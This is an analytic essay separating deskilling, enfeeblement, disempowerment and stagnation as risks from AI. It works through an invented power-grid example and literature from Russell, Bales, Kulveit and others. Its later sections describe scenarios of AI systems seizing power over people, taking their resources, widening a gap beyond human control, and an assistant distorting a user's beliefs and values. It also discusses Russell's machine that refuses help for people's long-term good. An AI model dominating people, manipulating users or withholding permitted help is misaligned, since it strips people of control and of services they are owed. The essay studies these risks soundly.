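# Enfeeblement, deskilling, disempowerment and stagnation: how they differ and which of them the risk arguments need

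## Four kinds of loss and the questions that separate them

Deskilling, enfeeblement, disempowerment and stagnation are four losses people might suffer as they hand more of their work and decisions to machines. Deskilling is the loss of particular skills by workers or a whole occupation. Enfeeblement is humanity's loss of the competence to run its own civilization. Disempowerment is a loss of power over what happens, and stagnation is a long halt in progress.

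The four terms have different origins. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) traces "deskilling" to the political economist Harry Braverman, who in 1974 described the breaking up of skilled work into simple standard tasks. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), lists permanent stagnation alongside extinction as a way humanity could lose its future. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with naming enfeeblement as a long-term danger of AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states.

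Writing on AI risk often treats these losses as one. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that sorts risks into a taxonomy, groups under one heading people who feel disempowered, people who can no longer shape a fulfilling life and people who become "cognitively enfeebled". These losses may well occur together, but each can also occur without the others, so an argument for one does not establish the rest.

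### One power grid, four losses

Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid. Supply has to match demand at every moment. When supply falls short, the frequency of the current drops, and if the shortfall continues, protective equipment starts cutting customers off. Engineers in a control room used to keep the grid balanced by forecasting the evening peak, holding some power stations in reserve and telling others to raise or lower their output. The AI system now does all of this, but a ministry keeps the legal right to overrule or replace it.

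In the first version of the story, the engineers forget how to balance the grid by hand. They lose a skill, meaning a person's ability to perform a task to a given standard without the aid. The definition includes "without the aid" because, with the AI system on, the control room delivers a steady grid whether or not anyone in it could do the job alone, so good results are no proof of skill. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, proposes periodic checks of doctors' reasoning with the AI switched off, for much the same reason.

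"Deskilling" covers two different events. Natali and colleagues mainly use the word for a person's loss of existing skills through lack of practice. Braverman uses it for management redesigning a job so that it needs less skill. The grid company might do this by replacing its forty shift engineers with a smaller staff who get six weeks' training, acknowledge alarms and read out instructions. Natali and colleagues treat the two senses as aligned, and one can easily lead to the other, but either can happen alone. The day after the redesign, the forty engineers have forgotten nothing, though the job no longer requires what they know. And an engineer who keeps her title, pay and written duties may, after ten quiet years, be unable to carry out any of those duties.

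A trainee who joins after the changeover has no manual balancing skill to lose, but she may never learn it if the machine does all the tasks on which earlier trainees practised. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, call this never-skilling, the failure to acquire a competence that should have formed. Natali and colleagues use a near-equivalent term, "upskilling inhibition", which emphasises the missing opportunities to learn. Never-skilling is harder to notice than the loss of an existing skill, because the trainee has no better past performance to compare with her present one. Tsim and colleagues also describe mis-skilling, where a learner acquires a flawed competence that appears sound. For example, the trainee might have learned about outages from fluent explanations that were wrong.

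In the second version, no one in the country can judge or repair the grid any longer. This takes more than many individual engineers losing their skills, because the country may still have manuals, a simulator, a university department and a few retired people who could train a new shift within the year. It would then have kept its collective competence, which is what a society can do through its people, institutions, records and training taken together, whoever holds the individual skills. Research on health care uses the phrase more narrowly. *How to be a very safe maternity unit*, an ethnographic study, applies it to performance that cannot be reduced to the sum of individual competencies, because staff make sense of events together, depend on one another and draw on shared knowledge. *Beyond Individualism and Independence* describes it more briefly as "the distributed capacity of a system".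 Extending the idea from a hospital ward to a society adds archives, schools and suppliers.

All of that is gone in the second version. The university department has closed, and the manuals describe equipment scrapped years ago. When the AI system reports that a transformer failed from overheating, nobody can tell whether that is true.

Even so, this country can hire engineers from abroad. Enfeeblement is when humanity as a whole lastingly loses the competence to run, judge and redirect its own civilization. For the grid, running means keeping the lights on, judging means knowing whether they are staying on through good management or luck, and redirecting means making the grid serve a different purpose, such as supplying hospitals before factories in a shortage. The example would illustrate enfeeblement only if every country had lost this competence, both for its grid and for farming, medicine,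 law and most other things people rely on.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses "enfeeblement" to mean physical or mental weakening, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses it to mean the erosion of capabilities and agency together, and Rousse uses it to mean a fading capacity to care about things. These uses are all legitimate, but for clarity the rest of this report uses only the meaning given above.

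In the third version, the engineers practise every week and could run the grid tomorrow, but their decisions no longer affect it. They write a plan each morning, and the grid runs as it would have without the plan. This is disempowerment, a loss of power, where power means the ability to get outcomes one wants or to influence decisions, whatever one's skills. Kulveit and colleagues similarly define disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Power in this sense takes several forms, from money to votes.

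The engineers could have reached this position in two ways. Parliament might have repealed their right to give orders, so that they lost formal control, the recognised right to decide, approve, veto or dismiss. Or they might still have that right but find that their orders change nothing, perhaps because the AI system settles contracts with power stations hours before the engineers' plan arrives and nobody can afford to break them. They would then have lost effective control, the ability to make outcomes follow their aims by using the right. Economists make a related distinction between formal and real authority. The ministry in the country where nobody understands the grid also has formal control. It is less clear how much effective control it can have, since a minister with no competent advisers can still sack a supplier.

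In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define disempowerment for a single person in a single situation. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This is narrower than power over outcomes in general, but it also separates power from skill. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without losing power, because the skill was not needed for seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values.

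In the fourth version, the grid works but never improves. A century later, it loses the same share of power along its lines, fails as often and costs as much to run. Stagnation is a long halt or near-halt in technological, economic or intellectual progress. The engineers may be excellent and fully in charge, and they or the voters may prefer the grid as it is. Conversely, an AI system could improve the grid every year in a country where no one understands it.

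Bostrom's permanent stagnation is broader than this fourth grid suggests. It includes every future in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Progress might level off permanently, which he calls plateauing. Civilization might also collapse and never recover, or collapse and recover endlessly.

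### Who, what, compared with what, and for how long

We can distinguish these cases by asking who loses (a person, an occupation or humanity), what they lose (ability, power or progress), whether the loss is relative to their own past or to the machines, and whether anyone can undo it.

| Loss | Who loses | What they lose | Compared with | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | A person or an occupation | Ability | Their own past, or what the job used to require | The definition leaves this open |
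| Never-skilling | A person or a generation of trainees | Ability | What trainees would otherwise have learned | The definition leaves this open |
| Enfeeblement | Humanity | Ability, in the form of collective competence | Humanity's own past | Not soon: the loss is lasting by definition |
| Disempowerment | Anyone from one person to humanity | Power | Their own past, or the power of machines and other people | The definition leaves this open |
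| Stagnation | A society or humanity | Progress | Earlier progress, or the progress that was possible | Perhaps: the halt is long but need not be permanent |

The comparison is the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose that when the AI system arrived, it and the engineers could each deal with 90 out of 100 sudden disturbances without cutting anyone off. Ten years later the system can deal with 99, while the engineers, who have kept practising, can still deal with 90. They have fallen behind the system without getting worse at anything.

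Suppose instead that the system has stayed at 90 while the engineers, out of practice, have slipped to 81. The gap is again nine, but all of it comes from absolute decline. Let *h* be human ability and *m* be machine ability. Absolute decline means that *h* has fallen, and falling behind means that *m* − *h* has grown. The gap can grow while *h* falls, stays the same or rises. If the engineers had improved to 93 and the system to 99, they would be better at their work than ever before but still six behind. Practice drills might reverse the slide to 81, but they would do little for engineers whom the machine overtook even though they had been drilling all along.

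Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write down a gap of the same form. They subtract society's capacity to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI systems from the capabilities of those systems:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

The gap *G* widens whenever the first quantity grows faster than the second, even if both are growing. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is shorthand rather than a measurement. They add that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may still leave enough margin, and that a steady gap may have been unsafe from the start.

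Falling behind leaves a person's ability intact, but it can reduce their power. The engineers at 90 know as much as before, but once a machine reaches 99, the company has less reason to consult them and they have less to bargain with. This is one way a country can end up with the grid where able people are ignored.

Disempowerment can also be relative or absolute, and Kulveit and colleagues separate the two in the economy. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. For example, households might use twice as much electricity as they did two generations ago but fall from half of all demand to a fiftieth, so grid planners stop planning around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI operations outbid them for energy and land.

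A skill can also fall short because the task has changed. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) describes doctors who learned to recognise diseases under one set of categories and now work in a medicine that regroups patients by molecular markers and risk scores. Their skill is intact by the old standard but no longer fits the work. A grid engineer who learned to run a grid with a dozen large coal plants and now runs one with a million rooftop solar panels is in a similar position. Germenis deliberately calls this "deskilling". Under the definitions used here, the engineer still has the old skill and lacks one that the new task needs, though from the control room this may look the same as losing a skill.

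The fourth question, whether anyone can undo the loss, concerns dependence, a state in which withdrawing a system would leave its users unable to meet needs they now meet through it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a future AI infrastructure to power grids, "which cannot be shut off without immense costs". Dependence differs from incompetence. Modern cities depend on electricity although plenty of people know how to generate it. In the invented country, a grid of a million small devices may need adjusting faster than any human can act, so even superb engineers could not do without the software. Conversely, engineers who have forgotten how to balance the grid by hand do not depend on any particular AI system if an older control program is ready to take over.

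For Sienicki and Sienicki, disempowerment becomes permanent when no realistic means of restoring human influence is left, which they allow could happen while people stay alive and prosperous. Delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

An existential catastrophe is also permanent by definition. The term means an event or process, such as extinction, that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow. A war might leave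 survivors at subsistence level and advanced civilization might never return, or a totalitarian regime might take lasting control of the world. Either could be about as bad as extinction.

None of the four grids is an existential catastrophe. Each is one system in one country, and nothing rules out recovery. Even a worldwide plateau of a hundred years would not be Bostrom's permanent stagnation if progress then resumed, though people living through it could not be sure whether their stagnation was permanent. Greaves raises this difficulty with the example of a seemingly permanent dictatorship. If "existential catastrophe" refers to the value that the future in fact loses, nobody can be certain at the time that one has occurred, but Greaves still considers that definition reasonable. A different worry motivates definitions in terms of expected value. Helping someone across the road might unforeseeably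 lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later, and it seems a little strange to call the help itself a catastrophe. On an expected-value definition, an event can qualify because it makes a good future much less likely, even if recovery remains possible.

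## The view that lost competence is the danger

E. M. Forster imagined something close to enfeeblement in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Humanity lives underground, one person to a room, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, light, medicine and conversation. Vashti spends her days giving and hearing lectures over the communication system. She laughs when her son Kuno, who has seen the surface of the earth, tells her that the Machine is stopping.

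The people who designed the Machine left full directions when they died, and each of their successors mastered a portion. But the better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's, until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". The documents and many narrow skills survive, but nobody can put them together. This is a loss of collective competence more than ordinary deskilling.

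The decline is slow at first. A gasping sigh appears in the music. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it takes complaints only through the same committee. No repair comes, and after a while she hears the sigh as part of the melody. People get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater in the same way. When beds stop appearing all over the world, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Late in the crisis, the people of Sumatra are asked to study the central power station, which is in France. Then the communication system fails, and soon the light and air go too.

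A critic could answer that Forster's civilization just needed a better Machine, but Stuart Russell's version of the worry does not depend on a breakdown.

### A trillion years of learning

Russell's argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) starts from the effort that education takes. Each generation has to relearn what the last one knew how to do, and he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. That is ten years each for a hundred billion people, roughly the number who have ever lived. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Russell says "it's all because you have to", since society would break down without the learning.

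A textbook can store the method for setting a broken leg, but a surgeon still has to learn it. A machine that stores the method and also sets the leg removes the practical reason for anyone to learn it.

Schools and universities also motivate learning with grades, accolades and prizes, but Russell thinks these rewards exist mostly because the learning was useful. Once it is no longer useful, he says, "we might see it decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it". Rousse notes that in the book Russell compares the result to being "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

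Most of the trillion person-years of human learning was done by people who are now dead, and what the living know lasts about as long as a working life. If the youngest engineer who can balance a power grid is thirty, and nobody is training to replace her, the last working engineer with that skill will retire in about thirty-five years. After that, a country that wanted the skill back would have to relearn it from documents and whatever the retired engineers could remember.

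Wiblin doubts that learning would stop, because plenty of people study things that are no use in their jobs, and AI systems could make education far more entertaining. Russell answers that curiosity depends on culture, and points to stories of children raised by wolves, who do not grow up to write poetry or study physics. The comparison is extreme, since children in an automated society would still have parents, libraries and other children. The stories show that curiosity needs a culture, but not whether automation would destroy that culture.

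Chess is a better test, but it supports Wiblin less than it first seems to. People still study the game, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But chess is fun, and it can survive if only enthusiasts take it up. To keep its competence, a civilization would need enough people to learn sewage treatment, insolvency law and transformer maintenance to a professional standard, with no prospect of a job. Curiosity might motivate some of that study, but it is hard to believe it would motivate all of it.

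Wiblin also asks why people should go on supervising the machines. If the systems keep proving reliable, humans will have less and less to add, and they could skip school and throw parties. Russell replies that what people find fulfilling depends on the society that raised them, and that they can adapt to almost anything. His reply does not depend on the machines failing. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, clones whose purpose is to supply organs accept their fate. So people who left everything to the machines might be content, but their contentment would not show that all was well. Russell ranks a future with very little autonomy, knowledge or learning as a disaster alongside nuclear war and climate change.

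People therefore have two separate reasons to fear losing competence. They may need it when machines fail or go wrong, and a life without it may be a poor one even if machines never fail. Someone who would be happy with such a life can still worry about machines failing.

### A machine that declines to help

Russell's technical proposal might seem to worsen the loss of competence, because it calls for machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell argues that this uncertainty would make machines more deferential and easier to control.

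He told Wiblin that such a machine would not enfeeble people, because in the long run people do not want to be enfeebled. It would sometimes refuse to help, just as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. The writer Brian Christian, whose work Rousse discusses, similarly argues that a good carer sometimes acts against what a person wants at the moment for their own good, and that a carer who spoils people would enfeeble them.

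The shoelace reply shows that a helpful machine need not do everything, but it is less clear how the machine would determine when it should refuse. Parents know that their child will eventually have to manage alone, whereas an adult with a reliable assistant may never have to. The evidence from behaviour is also mixed. Someone who pays for a Spanish course and then has the machine translate every menu has shown two preferences, and the machine has to decide which is deeper. If people are as adaptable as Russell says, a generation that never learned to tie shoelaces may not mind being unable to.

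Refusing to help also has drawbacks. A machine that withholds help for people's long-term good takes a decision away from them, so it protects their ability by slightly reducing their power. They may also switch to a competitor's machine that will help.

Russell told Wiblin, "I don't have a solution for the enfeeblement problem," and the remedy he sketches is mainly cultural. According to Rousse, the book calls for an ethos of "autonomy, agency, and ability". In the interview, Russell proposes decades of research and educational reform to make people much better at work such as looking after children and the elderly, where he expects humans to keep an advantage. He contrasts the orthopaedic surgeon, whose skill rests on what he estimates is a trillion dollars of research, with the babysitter, who earns little because nobody has learned how to do the job really well. His proposal would give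 people something worth learning, but they still wouldn't learn how to run systems such as a power grid.

### How weakness could lead to catastrophe

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger use "enfeeblement" to mean physical or mental weakening, and argue that it would threaten the value of human society as it now exists. Because their report is about human extinction, they also need to explain how this weakening could lead to extinction.

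In their account, machines take over most or all human labour, after which people may grow weaker in body and mind. Individuals and institutions then make worse decisions and mismanage the hazardous technologies they inherited from earlier generations. This raises the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by those technologies.

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose that officer's distant successors have the same screens and rulebook but don't understand how satellites go wrong. They would be more likely to make a fatal mistake, even if the warheads were no more powerful than before.

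Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give a formula that helps to show what has changed:

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}}{\text{Ability to cope}}$$

Hazard is how severe and widespread a source of danger is, exposure is how far people are subject to it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The formula is notional, and the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. In the missile example, hazard and exposure stay the same while the ability to cope falls, so the risk rises.

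Even a small change of this kind adds up over time. If the yearly chance of a fatal mistake is a constant *p*, the chance of at least one in a century is $1-(1-p)^{100}$. With invented figures, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 10% over the century, and 1 in 200 becomes about 39%.

Critch and Krueger accordingly class enfeeblement as a hazardous social condition, which makes other dangers worse. They place it in a second tier of risks, below a first tier of events in which someone deploys an AI system that is both misaligned and "prepotent", meaning that it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that humans could not stop it. They suggest that enfeeblement could make four such events more likely: developers might fail to coordinate, fail to see that a system is prepotent, fail to see that it is misaligned, or lose control over whether it is deployed. They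 leave out a fifth, in which someone deploys the system voluntarily. That seems right, since someone could do this on purpose without having made a mistake.

This mechanism works only if the weakened people are still in charge of the dangerous technology. If machines had also taken over the missile warnings and handled them properly, human weakness would do no harm in this way. Critch and Krueger's argument therefore depends on people losing ability while keeping a good deal of power.

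On this view, some safety research may also add to the danger. Critch and Krueger list enfeeblement as a possible side effect of successfully getting one AI system to serve one person well. As such assistants improve, people will hand over more tasks, and their own abilities may atrophy further.

Critch and Krueger propose that society agree on measures of cognitive ability, such as attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, and keep tracking them alongside measures of physical health to catch a decline early. They point to existing research on how the internet and other media affect health, but note that much of it is observational, which makes it hard to give clear policy advice. For example, if heavy users of a technology have short attention spans, the technology may have shortened them, or people with short attention spans may be more drawn to the technology.

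These measures would probably detect a decline in a population's numeracy. But because they test people one at a time, they might find nothing wrong in Forster's world before the end. For example, the people of a country could have excellent working memory even if none of them knew how to restart its power grid.

### What each definition names

Critch and Krueger define enfeeblement in terms of ability, without including power, and treat the loss of economic bargaining power as a separate condition. Other writers combine the two. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes a decline of human autonomy in which people lose both ability and power, though "enfeeblement" is not its central term.

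| Source | What people lose | Ability, power or both |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger | Physical or mental strength | Ability |
| Russell, in the 80,000 Hours interview | Their own capabilities and autonomy | Both, with the emphasis on ability |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Know-how and self-government | Both |
| Krook | Control over their own lives, and then skills | Both, with power going first |
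| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Capabilities and agency | Both |
| Rousse | The capacity to care about things | Ability |

The joined definitions differ in which loss comes first, and Hendrycks and Mazeika give both orders. In their main text, people delegate increasingly important functions, know-how erodes, and humanity "loses the ability to self-govern" and depends completely on machines. In their appendix, organisations first cede control to AI systems to keep up with a faster world. People then become economically irrelevant, displaced workers struggle to return to work, and nobody has much incentive to learn. Both sequences are plausible, but they call for different remedies. Training more engineers might interrupt the first, but in the second those engineers would have nowhere to work.

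In Krook's scenario, too, people give up control first. The AI is far more intelligent than they are and acts in their interests, and they hand it one decision after another because it decides better. Eventually they must either choose for themselves and do worse, or submit. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to manage the affairs of someone it judges unable to manage them. People then lose their skills because they no longer use them.

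Krook assumes that no reward could make up for lost autonomy, and supports this by recalling American slaveholders who claimed that the people they enslaved were happy. The example is a good reason to distrust reports of contentment from people who are not free. But slaveholders exploited the people they claimed to look after, and Krook assumes an AI that does not, so the comparison cannot show that autonomy outweighs every benefit. A reader could accept Krook's whole prediction and still think some benefits worth the loss of autonomy.

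*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the two losses as reinforcing each other. Each act of delegation makes sense by itself but makes it a little harder to manage without the machine, so people delegate more. The most serious loss is that of the ability to recognise when the machine's advice is inappropriate. Someone who can no longer draw up a household budget can still get a good one from an AI system, but if they also can't recognise a bad budget, they won't know when to stop relying on the system.

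Someone who thinks lost competence is the danger can still accept the loss of many skills. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human intelligence, helps to separate the skills people can safely give up from those they cannot. Nobody deserves criticism for leaving most investment decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial. But a person who always defers to an AI adviser on serious moral choices, and can only repeat its reasons when asked for a justification, has arguably failed to develop an important part of themselves.

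Rousse thinks that people's capacity to care is most at risk, and that even Russell has misidentified the main danger. Rousse divides this capacity into four skills that need practice. People have to be open to things striking them as important. They have to put a vague sense that something is wrong into words that others can act on, as the phrase "sexual harassment" helped women organise against mistreatment at work. They have to commit themselves without guarantees, and they have to coordinate with others by making requests and keeping promises.

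Suppose some villagers feel uneasy about a planned power line. An AI system could draft an objection before they have worked out what bothers them, choose the option most likely to succeed and handle all the correspondence. They might win without practising any of the four skills.

Care in this sense is an ability, but unlike balancing a grid, it supplies the aims that other abilities serve. People could keep their technical skills and their votes but stop caring what they did with them. Rousse's idea of care also raises a problem for Russell's design, in which a machine learns people's values from their behaviour. Rousse argues that people create values by caring, talking, committing themselves and acting together, and that values do not already exist in finished form for a machine to find. If people did less of this, the machine would have less to learn. Rousse offers an interpretation,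 though, and does not measure whether AI is eroding care. AI could also strengthen care, for example by freeing someone from evening paperwork to see more of their friends.

### Is self-government a competence?

Definitions that join two kinds of loss are open to the objection that they hide a causal claim. If "enfeeblement" means the loss of both know-how and self-government, evidence that know-how is fading also seems to show that self-government is fading, though that needs a separate argument.

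*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 experts, includes a scenario in which people delegate decisions to the same AI tools, owned by two companies. People become worse at critical thinking, and the companies gain influence. Delegation causes both effects, but either could be reversed without the other. Breaking up the companies might reduce their influence without improving people's thinking, and the companies might remain just as influential even if schools taught critical thinking better.

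Defenders of the joined definitions can reply that self-government is itself a competence. To govern themselves, people have to form aims, understand roughly what their options are, tell whether those acting for them are serving those aims, and change course if they are not. People who cannot do this do not govern themselves, even if their constitution says they do. On this view, the definitions contain no hidden causal claim, because losing that competence is one way of losing self-government.

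Sienicki and Sienicki give the reply some practical support. An organisation may keep its legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Its ability to revise the arrangement may shrink as people lose the knowledge, resources or organisation to manage without the system. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this loss is inevitable. Independent fallback systems, retained experts and rehearsed handovers can make a system easier to interrupt.

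The reply works for a fairly small set of competences. A parliament needs to be able to find out from someone it has good reason to trust whether the power grid is safe, but it does not need to know how to balance the grid. If people lose the ability to find out, they have lost part of their self-government. If they lose only the ability to balance the grid, the causal question still has to be answered, because someone must show that people who cannot do a job will also become unable to judge it. That seems to depend on the job, since diners who cannot cook judge restaurants quite well, while patients often find it hard to judge surgeons.

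Competence is also not enough for self-government. A licensed driver in prison has the skill to drive but no car and no way out, and "ability to self-govern" can likewise mean either the skill or the opportunity. Krook's main example of a conservatorship is that of the singer Britney Spears, which lasted from 2008 to 2021. During those years she toured the world, gave complicated performances and choreographed dances, while her father controlled her money, her work and her daily schedule. More practice at running her own life would not have freed her from the arrangement, which she had to ask a judge to end.

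## The view that lost power is the danger

A conservatorship takes away someone's control over their own life but leaves their skills intact. Some writers on AI risk think something similar could happen to humanity. They think the main danger is that people will lose their say over what happens, whether or not they keep their skills.

### Power over people and power to do things

Power can mean power over people or power to do things. One person has power over another if the first can get the second to do something they would not otherwise do, as a prison governor can with prisoners. A person has power to do things if they can take a wide range of actions, as someone with savings, a car and a free afternoon can without controlling anyone. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales starts from this distinction and describes three ways AI systems might disempower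 humanity.

Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach has legitimate power over the players, because they consent to the coach deciding how they train and who plays where, and they benefit from it. On his definition, domination requires only the ability to control people, so a master who never gives an order still dominates his slave.

Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good life, for example by finding food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. If one human dictator made all those decisions, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, even though almost everyone would have lost their influence.

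People could suffer one of these losses without the others. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep the Earth while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilization of their own. People might live well and govern themselves, but they would have no say in most of what civilization did.

Only incapacitation overlaps with lost ability. People who forget how to grow food or make friends have less power to build a good life. But in Bales's account, AI systems incapacitate people mainly by taking their resources, and a farmer who loses her land cannot grow wheat even if she knows how. Domination and disenfranchisement do not involve lost ability, since competent people can still have a master or be denied a say.

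Domination may even depend on people remaining capable. Bales gives two reasons why an AI system might want power over people: to use their labour, and to stop them from interfering. Neither reason applies to people who can do nothing useful and pose no threat. The argument for seeking such power therefore works only in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where AI systems are strong enough to control people but still have something to gain or fear from them. An AI system would have less reason to dominate enfeebled people, but no more reason to leave them any land.

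Bales points out that when AI systems gain power, humans must lose it only if it is power over people. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do many new things, but the patients gain too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal, and this concerns power to do things. To show that humans would lose power, someone must add that the systems would take what people need or use their power to control them.

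Bales thinks the most radical losses depend largely on whether AI systems have long-term, large-scale goals. A system that has to advise on one stock trade in the next minute has little reason to take over the world, but a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might have one. He thinks the arguments for expecting such extreme goals and capabilities are speculative.

### Losing power when nobody needs you

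Bales is concerned with AI systems that seize power, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario, which they call gradual disempowerment, in which no AI system has to do so. They argue for it in six steps, without assuming that anyone loses a skill.

| Claim | Does it assume that people lose skills? |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, states and other large systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will. | No |
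| 2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting, and because the systems run on human labour and thought. | No. It assumes only that people have useful skills now. |
| 3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people will have less influence over them, and the results may drift away from what people want. | No. Machines only have to be better or cheaper. |
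| 4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. | No |
| 5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse. | No |
| 6. If the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to survive. That would be an existential catastrophe. | No. It describes lost power, whatever the cause. |

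The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which Kulveit and colleagues explain using coffee. People can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and customers can pay for it mainly because they do useful work themselves. Businesses serve ordinary people largely because ordinary people do most of the work and spending. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

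Suppose a machine makes coffee as good as a barista's for £4 an hour. A café then has no reason to pay her much more than that for the same work, even if she is better at it than ever. She could look for other work, but if machines undercut her in every job she could do, her income will fall with the cost of the machines. She will then have less influence as a customer over what businesses produce, even though she has lost none of her skill.

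In the past, workers who lost their jobs to machines could move into tasks that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could compete with people across almost all mental work. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would not prove that workers were safe, but the argument would also be hard to test early on.

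Skills play one supporting role in the paper's argument. People may stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace, which would speed up the change. Without this effect the change would be slower, but the argument would still hold.

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to the third claim. Most do no paid work, but they have plenty of political influence in many democracies. Defenders can reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and in states that still depend on those workers. Nobody has seen what happens to pensions and votes when a state can do without almost everyone's work.

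People might also keep their influence by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who doubts that ownership would be enough during very fast growth. The English landed aristocracy owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that owners can lose out to other people who find better uses for capital, but it is weaker evidence that human owners as a group would lose out to machines, especially if the law barred machines from owning anything.

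### States that can do without their citizens

Governments have long needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need, as much as elections, has made states serve their citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. They say that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this investment helped bring about democracy two generations later.

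Kulveit and colleagues draw their main comparison with rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. Where people pay little tax, they tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to have a similar relationship with its people. The citizens of a rentier state may be as well educated as anyone else, but they have less influence because the government relies less on their work.

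Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it continued to tax its citizens heavily, so it never became fully independent of them. But the comparison may understate the danger, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks, whom AI might replace. No past state has been able to do without its people to that extent, so history cannot settle how such a state would behave.

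A natural remedy would be for governments to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This could prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would leave people dependent on the state after they had lost their economic leverage over it.

Their distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment applies to the state as well as the economy. In the relative form, a government might reduce crime and improve public services while the votes and protests of its nominally sovereign citizens change less and less. In the absolute form, people struggle to keep even basic freedoms. Laws might become too complicated for anyone to follow without an AI system, or the state might come to treat human decisions as a security risk. In Bales's terms, relative disempowerment is disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and absolute disempowerment includes both.

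Kulveit and colleagues give many Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools help their artists produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures are marginal within the states around them. The example shows that a culture can flourish while lacking influence, but not how AI would cause such a loss of influence, because these peoples lost power mainly through conquest and dispossession.

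### Disempowerment in a single conversation

Sharma and colleagues look for disempowerment on a much smaller scale, in one person's interactions with an AI assistant. They call this situational disempowerment, and it can affect the person's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is worthless scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when she does not see things that way, which would distort her value judgment. Or she might be clear about her view but short of time, and let the assistant write a public comment that misrepresents it, which would distort her action. In this last case she has lost some power over the outcome but no ability, because she could have written a faithful comment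 herself.

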